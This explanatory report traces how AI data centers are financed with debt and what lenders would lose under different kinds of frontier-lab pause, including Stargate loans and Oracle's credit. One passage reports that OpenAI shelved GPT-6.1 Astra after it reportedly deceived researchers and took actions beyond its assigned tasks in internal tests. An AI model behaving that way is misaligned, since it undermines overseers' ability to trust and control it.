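# Debt-financed AI data centers and what lenders would lose if a frontier lab paused

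## How AI data centers came to be built with borrowed money

An AI data center is a building that houses many thousands of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use the chips to train AI models and to answer users' requests. For most of the cloud era, the largest technology companies owned their data centers and paid for them with cash from their businesses. Spending has since outgrown that cash, and banks, bond investors, insurers and private funds now lend much of the difference. They expect to be repaid from rent and service fees over many years.

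Part of that money comes from a few frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab might pause, which means halting some or all of its AI development for safety reasons. For example, it could stop training new models but keep selling access to the old ones. Whether any borrower would then default depends on who owes what to whom, and several contracts often separate the lab from the lender.

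### From the lab to the lender

A lab such as Anthropic needs enormous computing capacity but owns little of it. It buys capacity from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud and data-center operator such as Microsoft, or from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that rents out AI chips and usually borrows heavily to buy them. The cloud company may own the building or rent it from a developer, which finds the land, secures a power connection and puts up the structure. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes a common arrangement called the "powered shell", in which the developer supplies a building with electricity and the tenant brings its own servers.

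The lab pays the cloud company from its sales and its investors' money, the cloud company pays rent to the developer, and the developer pays its lenders out of the rent. Google and Meta each fill two of these roles, since they train frontier models on capacity they own or lease themselves. Either could stop training and still pay its rent from advertising revenue.

The developer seldom borrows in its own name. Instead, it sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns a single project, such as one campus in Texas, and borrows against it. This is project finance, in which lenders rely mainly on the project's income for repayment and hold its buildings and contracts as security. Some lenders may be banks. Others may supply private credit, which means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of from banks or the public bond markets. For example, a fund might lend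 pension savers' money to the company that owns the Texas campus.

An SPV can own chips as well as buildings. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created one to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing capacity, as Stefan Hepp recounts in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* The vehicle buys chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the lease payments to pay its lenders.

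Lenders care most about who signs the lease. An investment-grade credit rating is a rating agency's judgment that a borrower is unlikely to default, and many insurers and pension funds can hold only limited amounts of anything rated lower. The big hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings. In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating, and the Columbia real-estate economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) judged in *Financing the AI Buildout* that they could not support large infrastructure loans by themselves. So the lab signs with a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler signs the long lease, and the lender relies on the hyperscaler's credit rather than the lab's.

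In return, the hyperscaler takes on the risk that the lab stops paying. The hyperscaler would still owe the rent, so the developer's lenders may be unaffected. A neocloud with a weak credit rating gives lenders much less protection. In that case, according to Cleary Gottlieb, investors look for a guaranty from a parent company or a hyperscaler, or estimate what another tenant would pay for the building. The Anthropic chip deal relies on the credit of Broadcom, which makes the chips. Broadcom promised to cover the shortfall if a sale of the chips brought in less than the outstanding debt, which let the senior lenders charge an interest rate close to Broadcom's own borrowing rate.

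### What a 200-megawatt campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, which draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, assuming 70 percent of the capacity goes to AI training hardware at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for equipment that will become obsolete long before the building does.

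Other estimates are lower. Cleary Gottlieb gives $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, including chips and servers, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million. At Cleary Gottlieb's figures, the same campus would cost $4.2 billion to $6.2 billion. The two estimates are fairly close for the building, which Cleary Gottlieb puts at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt. They differ almost entirely on the equipment, so any estimate of what lenders could recover from the chips starts from a less certain number than an estimate for the building.

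The split between building and equipment also explains why a project can carry far more debt, relative to its value, than the company that uses it. Hyperscalers tend to buy the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders finance the building and the power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt at 70 to 80 percent of the value of those physical assets, which is ordinary for project finance and real estate. Suppose lenders provide $2.0 billion towards the $2.6 billion building and power connection, and the tenant pays cash for its chips. Debt is then 77 percent of the value of what the SPV owns but only 24 percent of the cost of the whole campus. By comparison, Meta's debt at the end of 2025 was 25 percent of the book value of its equity and 4 percent of the market value. A hyperscaler's bondholders can be repaid from any of its businesses, while the SPV's lenders depend on one building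 and one lease. If the property loses more than 23 percent of its value, selling it will no longer repay them in full.

### One campus, one loan

Lenders check whether a project earns enough to carry its debt with the debt service coverage ratio (DSCR):

DSCR = cash available for debt payments ÷ debt payments due in the same period

The SPV just described owns the building and power connection but not the chips. In this example, it owes $2.0 billion at 7 percent interest and repays the loan over twenty years in equal yearly payments of $189 million. A hyperscaler rents the whole campus for $240 million a year, or $100 per kilowatt per month, and also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance, as hyperscalers often do. The interest rate, loan length and rent are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, while the construction cost and share of debt follow Van Nieuwerburgh.

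The DSCR is 240 ÷ 189, or 1.27. If the loan agreement requires at least 1.15 (another assumption), the rent can fall by about 10 percent, to $217 million, before the SPV breaches that requirement, and by about 21 percent before the SPV lacks the cash for its installment. A tenant that handed back a quarter of the campus and paid a quarter less would bring the ratio down to 0.95 and leave the SPV about $9 million short each year. A tenant that left altogether would leave it $189 million short each year until another tenant moved in. The calculation does not depend on whether the chips are running, so the ratio stays at 1.27 if the lab stops training but the hyperscaler keeps paying the full rent.

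Lenders want the tenant bound by contract for most of the loan's life because the rent repays the debt slowly. Repaying the same $2.0 billion loan in five years at 7 percent would take $488 million a year, about twice the rent. On the twenty-year schedule, the SPV still owes $1.72 billion after five years. Lenders also want a long contract because a campus built to one company's design may not suit another.

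Tenants have good reasons to refuse long leases. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. A company that signs for twenty years needs a building that can house several generations of chips nobody has designed yet, so nobody can specify their power and cooling needs. The company may also need less capacity, or need it somewhere else. One compromise, which Meta used at its Hyperion campus, is for the tenant to sign a series of short leases and promise to make up part of the building's lost value if it leaves.

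Several other terms recur in these contracts. The examples below use the same imaginary campus except where they name a company.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay contract | A contract under which the customer owes the agreed fee whether or not it uses the capacity | A lab reserves chips for three years, switches them off after one, and owes the fee for the other two |
| Covenant | A promise in a loan agreement, such as keeping a financial ratio above a set level | The SPV promises to keep its DSCR at 1.15 or higher |
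| Event of default | An event listed in a loan agreement that lets lenders demand early repayment or seize collateral | The SPV misses an installment and does not pay within the days of grace |
| Credit event | An event defined in a credit default swap, a form of insurance on debt, that triggers a payout | A cloud company files for bankruptcy, and a fund that bought a swap on its bonds collects |
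| Residual value guarantee | A promise to pay part or all of the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed floor when the tenant leaves | The floor is $1.7 billion, the campus sells for $1.2 billion, and the departing tenant pays the $500 million between them |
| Recourse | A lender's right to claim against a parent company or guarantor as well as the project | With recourse, lenders can pursue the developer for whatever a sale of the campus fails to repay |
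| Backstop | A promise by a third party, private or public, to pay or to buy capacity if the first party does not | Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy data-center capacity that CoreWeave could not sell |

### The size of the buildout and its debt

Through 2024, the largest technology companies covered most of their capital spending from operating cash flow, according to Chicago Booth. In 2025, the five big hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent about $380 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company filings and guidance, reports that all but Oracle expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion over the year and Microsoft about $170 billion, as *Why Big Tech earnings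 are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also reports.

Free cash flow is the operating cash a company has left after capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of those four companies fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow.

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $120 billion in 2025. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, the bond manager Brill (2026) lists sales for 2026 that add up to about $229 billion by late November. Amazon sold $99 billion and Alphabet $80 billion, both including bonds in foreign currencies, while Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each and Microsoft sold none.

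A wider measure comes from the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, the first to include a section on data-center borrowing. The Fed found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This debt made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. The Fed puts the public debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion.

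Hepp, in Chicago Booth, estimates that the outstanding debt includes about $520 billion of hyperscalers' own bonds, $250 billion of project and data-center finance, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, $200 billion of private credit, and $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against chips and other assets. The sum is close to the Fed's figure, but the Fed's excludes private credit, so the true total is probably higher than either. He says the private credit number is his own estimate.

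Tech companies have also made commitments that do not yet count as debt. A lease goes onto the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins, and a company can sign one years before the building is ready. The Fed counts more than $1 trillion of leases that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed but not started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Their actual debt should pass $800 billion by the end of 2026.

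The $3 trillion is the most the companies could ever have to pay, with no discount for payments due many years from now, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the number from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it consists of their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent, or roughly $120 billion. The rest is mostly good news for a developer's lenders, because they lend against signed leases from companies such as Amazon. It also means that a hyperscaler whose lab customers stopped buying would still have to pay for buildings it had not yet moved into.

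Many accounts of the buildout still rely on Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast of $2.9 trillion in data-center investment over the four years to 2028, with more than half coming from outside the hyperscalers. That total now looks low. The hyperscalers' own outlays for 2025 and 2026 come to about $1.1 trillion, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for 2027 alone. That would leave $0.8 trillion of the forecast for 2028, less than the year before, even though the companies are still raising their budgets. The comparison is rough because company totals include things like Amazon's warehouses and leave out what developers spend on buildings that the hyperscalers rent.

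The forecast was less accurate about where the debt would come from. Morgan Stanley expected about $800 billion from private credit over the four years and only $200 billion from corporate bonds. The hyperscalers have already sold about $350 billion of bonds in less than two years, though not all of that money went into data centers. Private credit is too poorly measured to judge the forecast with confidence, but the hyperscalers themselves have taken on more of the borrowing than expected. That makes a pause somewhat less dangerous to lenders as a group, since Alphabet can repay its bonds from search advertising whether or not a particular lab is training a model.

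Brill, whose firm may hold some of these bonds, is fairly confident that the hyperscalers can pay their debts. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. He expects their combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. Even so, lenders now press for faster repayment, stronger lease protections and more collateral, and they prefer finished buildings to construction sites.

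## Specifying which activities a pause would stop

A lender cannot tell whether a pause endangers a loan without knowing which activities would stop. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and spent nearly $10 billion on computing (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI). If it had stopped training new models but kept selling the old ones, its sales would have covered the computing bill and left about $7 billion for salaries and other costs. If it had also switched off its service, it would have owed much of the same bill with no sales.

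"Pause" can refer to at least five different halts:

| What stops | Revenue | Payments already contracted | Need for new capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | Existing models keep selling, but the lab loses the extra sales the new one would have brought | Unchanged | Little change |
| One training run | No immediate change, though the next model may arrive late | Unchanged, and the chips move to other work | Little change |
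| All frontier training, while the lab still serves customers | Continues at first, then may fall as rivals release better models | Still due, including for idle chips | Falls if the lab also stops expanding, but rises if sales drop before the contracts end |
| New computing commitments | Continues, but growth slows once the lab runs short of capacity | Unchanged, and they rise as capacity already on order is finished | Falls in later years, though existing orders still need funding |
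| All operations | Usage fees stop at once | Still due, with no sales to pay them | Rises sharply, just when the lab has least to offer investors |

The contracted payments barely change from row to row because of how labs buy and sell computing. Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases by October 2026, and it owes much of that however little it uses, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). By contrast, about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. A halt would therefore hurt lenders mainly through lost sales, which would leave the lab less able to pay what it owes.

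If a pause stopped only new commitments, lenders whose buildings already have tenants would lose nothing, but a developer hoping to sign a lab for its next campus might lose the deal. Orders already placed would still keep builders busy for some time. Anthropic's total commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, had reached about $895 billion by November.

### How much capacity a training halt would idle

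Labs use computing for research and development (R&D), including training, and for inference, which is running finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on other research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI used similar reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

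The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's spending for the first half of the year. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which fits the estimate of less than a third of the total in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for R&D computing is more than Anthropic spent on all computing, so it probably includes other research costs.

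| Lab and period | R&D, including training | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 73% | 27% | Company filing |

A halt to all R&D would thus end the current use of between half and three-quarters of a lab's capacity. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and half of that is equivalent to nearly five 200-megawatt campuses.

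Stopping one training run would free much less computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models companies release, took only a small share of R&D computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and a lab that cancels a run can move the chips to that work.

A halt to all frontier training falls in between, depending on which research the lab counts as frontier training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job on their chips and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their invented example, a lab working at full speed spends 66 percent of its computing on this work. A lab that has slowed down spends 20 percent on it, 51 percent on serving customers, and 29 percent on other work. The second lab has cut its capabilities research by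 more than two-thirds without switching off any chips, so it has the same computing bill but more capacity to sell.

Outsiders would need a way to check such a claim. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how labs allocate computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

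Whether a lab could sell the freed capacity depends on demand. Labs bill customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) described estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. In such a market, one lab could probably find users for its spare chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a halt to its R&D would have freed about 5 to 8 percent of the world total.

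Demand for tokens in general does not guarantee demand for a model that has stopped improving. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue compared with the quarter before. The lab might have to cut prices further to fill the extra capacity.

### Why the length of a halt matters

Lenders expect payment on fixed dates, whatever the reason for a halt. In the earlier example, the SPV that borrowed $2.0 billion against a 200-megawatt campus owes $189 million a year, or about $15.8 million a month if it pays monthly. If it also kept six months of payments in reserve, about $95 million, it could keep paying its lenders for six months after its tenant stopped paying rent.

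If the tenant resumes after three months, the SPV has used half its reserve and missed no payments. The rent exceeds the loan payments by about $4.3 million a month, so the SPV can refill the reserve in about eleven months. If the tenant never resumes and nobody replaces it, the SPV cannot make the seventh payment. The lender sees the same thing in both cases for the first three months: no rent, and a shrinking reserve. (The example ignores property taxes and upkeep, which would drain the reserve faster.)

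A lab with a take-or-pay contract would still owe rent during a pause, so the length of the pause also matters for the lab's own budget. Anthropic's contract with xAI reportedly costs $1.25 billion a month (Smalera 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). If Anthropic left that capacity idle, it would waste $3.75 billion over three months, or $15 billion over a year.

Computing bills would also grow during a halt, because labs order capacity long before they receive it. Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been roughly quadrupling each year. If that growth continued while sales stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the computing bill would overtake sales in about five months, after a three-month halt had ended.

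The calculation behind the five-month figure probably overstates the bill, because Anthropic buys some of its computing under expensive short-term deals that it could let lapse. It also had $146.6 billion in cash and available credit at the end of September. Sales could be lower or higher than assumed, since customers might leave or the lab might sell them the capacity it no longer needed for training.

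A lab may be unable to tell its lenders how long a pause will last. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's safety commitments, notes that the company's original policy implied a temporary pause in training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Such a pause would end when the safeguards were ready, and nobody can predict that date. Lenders would have to plan for an open-ended pause, even if the lab hoped to resume within weeks.

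### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The mildest kind of halt, withholding a model from release, has already happened. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October.

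Gangwar (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites *The New York Times* for the cancellation.

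OpenAI gave up one launch and any extra sales it would have brought. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Development continued, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company needed its computing capacity for all of this and had no obvious reason to cut its payments.

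It is unclear whether any lender or rating agency reacted to the cancellation. Shares in three neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell more than 30 percent in October, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. Reuters described investors comparing spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it brings in, a broader worry than one cancelled model. Even if every lender ignored the cancellation, that would be weak evidence of how they would react to a halt in training, because OpenAI still needed computing power.

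### Staff who want training to stop

Some lab employees want a much broader halt. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. Insiders are also debating whether to keep training but use future frontier models only internally.

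For lenders, that last option could be worse than a halt to training. The lab would keep paying for R&D, and might even order more capacity, while its customers could buy only aging models. Its costs would rise without the new products that were supposed to pay for them. As Mills mentions, the lab could recover some of the revenue by selling products and services that draw on the internal models.

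Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not report how many favor each course. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to training. OpenAI told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. That delay held up a single run, and Anthropic does not appear to have stopped its other work.

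An open-ended halt by one lab seems less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins. By his account, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If so, a lab that stopped training by itself could lose customers well before its computing contracts ended. An industry-wide halt would remove much of that risk, because customers would have no newer models to switch to.

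## Tracing OpenAI's payments to the lenders behind Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion program to build AI data centers, led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. At the campuses where Oracle is the tenant, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to a developer, and the developer pays its banks. An analyst who wants to know whether a halt at OpenAI would reach those banks can ask five questions about each loan:

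1. Who signed the lease? That company owes the rent, whoever uses the chips.
2. Who guarantees the lease? If a subsidiary signed it and the parent gave no guarantee, the landlord may have a claim only on the subsidiary.
3. Who borrowed? The borrower is usually an SPV, and its lenders may have no recourse to the developer behind it.
4. What secures the loan? The lenders can normally seize the building and take over the lease, but the chips often belong to someone else.
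5. When must the borrower refinance? A loan that comes due before the lease ends must find new lenders, even if the tenant has never missed a payment.

### Four campuses with one tenant

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, began with a $2.3 billion loan from JPMorgan Chase to build 206 megawatts, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (2025). The borrower is a joint venture of the asset manager Blue Owl and two developers, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and Oracle holds the lease. If the venture's stated size of $3.4 billion is the project's full cost, the loan covers about 68 percent of it.

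Two much larger loans pay for campuses in Shackelford County, Texas, and in Wisconsin. Vantage Data Centers is developing both, and Oracle intends to use them to supply OpenAI. The Edge Singapore puts the Texas loan at $23.25 billion and the Wisconsin loan at $14.75 billion, a total of $38 billion. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG led the package, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC) and Société Générale took portions in the first round.

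At the Texas campus, the answer to the first question is Oracle. The second has no public answer because the lease is confidential. On the third and fourth, the journalist Fahrutdinov, citing Bloomberg, reports that Vantage receives the money through two syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) and pledges assets as security.

The owners have put in little of their own money. Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal* describes an earlier version of the Texas plan, which combined $22 billion of debt with $3 billion from the investment firms Silver Lake and DigitalBridge. Debt would cover 88 percent of the cost, compared with the 70 to 80 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh considers ordinary. If the campus sold for 12 percent less than it cost, the owners would lose their entire investment, and the banks would bear any further loss. Lenders accept so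 little equity because they are relying more on Oracle's rent than on the building.

The fifth question is whether OpenAI might halt shortly before Vantage has to refinance. Vantage pays only interest during construction and repays the loans in installments once the sites are running, according to Parameter's *Oracle ORCL stock shares rise as 38B financing boosts AI ambitions*. Construction loans commonly last three to five years. If the Texas loan ran for four years from late 2025, Vantage would have to replace most of the $23.25 billion in late 2029. Each extra percentage point of interest on the new loan would cost about $230 million a year. A halt at OpenAI shortly before that date could hurt Vantage even if Oracle were still paying its rent, because new lenders would want to know who would use the campus for the next fifteen years.

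The fourth campus, Project Jupiter in New Mexico, has a loan of roughly $18 billion from about 20 banks. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) names SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG as the banks that administer it.

| Campus | Developer | Construction loan | Leading banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital | $2.3 billion | JPMorgan |
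| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | $23.25 billion | JPMorgan and MUFG |
| Wisconsin | Vantage | $14.75 billion | JPMorgan and MUFG |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | A separate developer | About $18 billion | SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG |

These loans total about $58 billion. The developers owe the money, so it does not appear in Oracle's own debt, but all four depend on Oracle's rent. At 7 percent interest with equal payments over twenty years, as in the earlier example, the developers would owe their banks about $5.5 billion a year.

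### Oracle's position between the leases and OpenAI

Oracle owes the developers rent even if OpenAI, which had no credit rating in March, stops paying. How well that protects the banks depends on Oracle's finances, which have weakened considerably over the past year.

At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $125.3 billion of borrowings and $37.1 billion of cash and securities (Oracle, 2026). It spent $28.5 billion on capital projects that quarter, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. Without $11.4 billion in advance payments from customers, free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion. Oracle also sold $20 billion of new shares that quarter.

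Oracle's leases are a larger commitment than its debt. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a Chinese market report, puts the data-center leases that Oracle has signed but not yet started at $288 billion. Assuming those leases last fifteen years on average, the rent will come to about $19 billion a year. Oracle's software support business, which depends little on AI, brought in $19.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. In the worst case, the new buildings would all earn nothing, and the rent would use up almost all of that revenue before Oracle paid its support staff or the $5.7 billion a year it now owes in interest. Oracle has other businesses and could sublet some of the space, so it would not necessarily default, but it could not pay for empty buildings as easily as Alphabet or Microsoft could.

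In October 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Oracle's adjusted net debt to rise from about $100 billion to $290 billion by fiscal 2028, according to Treasury & Risk's *Boom in Oracle CDS Market Shows Investors Want Hedge Against AI Crash* (2025).

All three major rating agencies still consider Oracle investment grade. The prospectus for its November 2026 bond sale listed expected ratings of Baa2 from Moody's, BBB from Fitch and BBB- from S&P, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, its lowest investment-grade rating, in July, when bond investors were already pricing the company's debt closer to junk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) lists heavy dependence on a few customers and an uncertain path to profit among S&P's reasons. Moody's has a negative outlook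 on its rating, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), so it may also cut. A one-notch cut would leave Oracle at Moody's lowest investment-grade rating.

Credit default swap prices suggest that investors are more worried than the agencies. On December 4, 2026, the yearly price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 384.87 basis points, or 3.85 percent of the amount insured, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a digest of a Reuters report. At that price, insuring $10 million of the debt costs about $385,000 a year, up from $139,000 in December 2025, based on the price Cooper reported for Reuters.

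A common shortcut turns a swap price into a rough probability of default:

yearly chance of default ≈ swap price ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

Traders often assume that lenders would lose 60 percent of what they are owed in a default. The yearly chance of default is then 3.85 ÷ 60, or 6.4 percent, and the chance of a default within five years is 1 − (1 − 0.064)⁵, or about 28 percent. At the December 2025 price, the five-year chance was about 11 percent.

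Both figures probably overstate the risk of default, because sellers of swaps charge extra for taking on risk and some buyers are banks protecting themselves against losses on other loans. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks involved in Oracle-linked construction loans were buying swaps on Oracle's debt. Trading in those swaps reached about $9.2 billion over ten weeks in late 2025, up from $410 million in the same period of 2024. Even so, investors clearly think a default has become considerably more likely.

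Investors connect Oracle's credit to OpenAI's sales. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent on the day the price of its credit default swaps hit a record, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. The yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47 percent. This happened without a pause, so a pause that cut OpenAI's revenue would probably draw a similar or stronger reaction.

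Oracle can still raise money, though on worse terms than it planned. In March 2026, it repeated that it did not expect to sell any bonds that year beyond a $50 billion package of debt and shares. By November, it was selling another $20 billion of bonds and shares. The bonds pay interest of 7.000 to 8.650 percent, and the new shares sold for 11.2 percent less than the previous closing price, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

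Oracle has reduced one part of its risk by asking customers to pay for chips in advance or bring their own. In June, Oracle (2026) put the value of such hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. If a customer left, Oracle would have less debt from buying the idle chips, but it would still owe rent on the building.

### Construction loans that banks could not sell

The banks that lead a construction loan promise the developer the full amount, pay it out as work progresses, and usually plan to sell portions to other banks and investors. Selling earns them fees and frees them to lend again. When the building is finished and the tenant has moved in, the developer takes out a longer loan or sells bonds to repay the construction lenders.

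The New Mexico loan followed this plan at first. The four lead banks recruited others and then set out to sell the debt more widely, with commitments due by late November 2025, according to the Reuters report in LexisNexis' *Banks lend $18 billion for Oracle-tied data center project*. By September 2026, the sale had stalled, and banks were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Selling the whole loan at those prices would have lost them $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion. Citing the *Financial Times*, 高 adds that the banks had to keep more Oracle-linked debt than they intended.

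A buyer who paid 90 cents on the dollar would gain 10 cents if the developer repaid in full. Over four years, that adds nearly 3 percentage points a year to the return, on top of the interest. Buyers were asking for this extra return while OpenAI was still training models and ordering capacity.

One reason is Oracle's declining credit, since repayment of these loans depends on its rent. Another is that banks limit how much they will lend against any one company, so a bank that already holds Oracle's bonds and a share of the Texas loan may have little room for the New Mexico debt. The evidence that these limits also blocked the $38 billion package is weaker, because it comes from SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), a set of AI-written summaries of another article. According to the summaries, banks had been unable to sell the Texas and Wisconsin debt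 for more than six months, and some had reached their internal limits on AI lending.

In the summer of 2026, the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans for the New Mexico site. Peck (2026) reports in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice in September, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. The notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule. Even so, Oracle's swap price rose, and its bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

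Peck suggests that the notice should give Oracle's bondholders some comfort, because a company that can postpone rent on an unfinished building keeps more cash to repay them. The same delay is bad for the banks that financed the building, because they may have to wait longer for the rent that repays their loan while the developer's interest bill keeps growing.

Swaps on Oracle would not protect the banks against that kind of delay. If the New Mexico developer ran out of money while Oracle kept paying its debts, a bank could lose money on the loan and collect nothing from its swaps. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) warns more broadly that when financing combines loans, insurance and payments tied to construction milestones, one failure can expose both backers and insurers to losses.

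In November, an unnamed holder tried to sell $500 million of data-center debt from about a dozen loans, including a piece tied to the New Mexico site (Ehsan, 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*).

The developer owes the same payments whether one bank holds the debt or fifty investors do, so a loan can go unsold without being in default. The more immediate effect is that a bank that cannot sell its old loans has less room to make new ones for future campuses. If OpenAI halted training now, the banks would also be holding more of the risk than they had planned.

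### SoftBank's route to OpenAI

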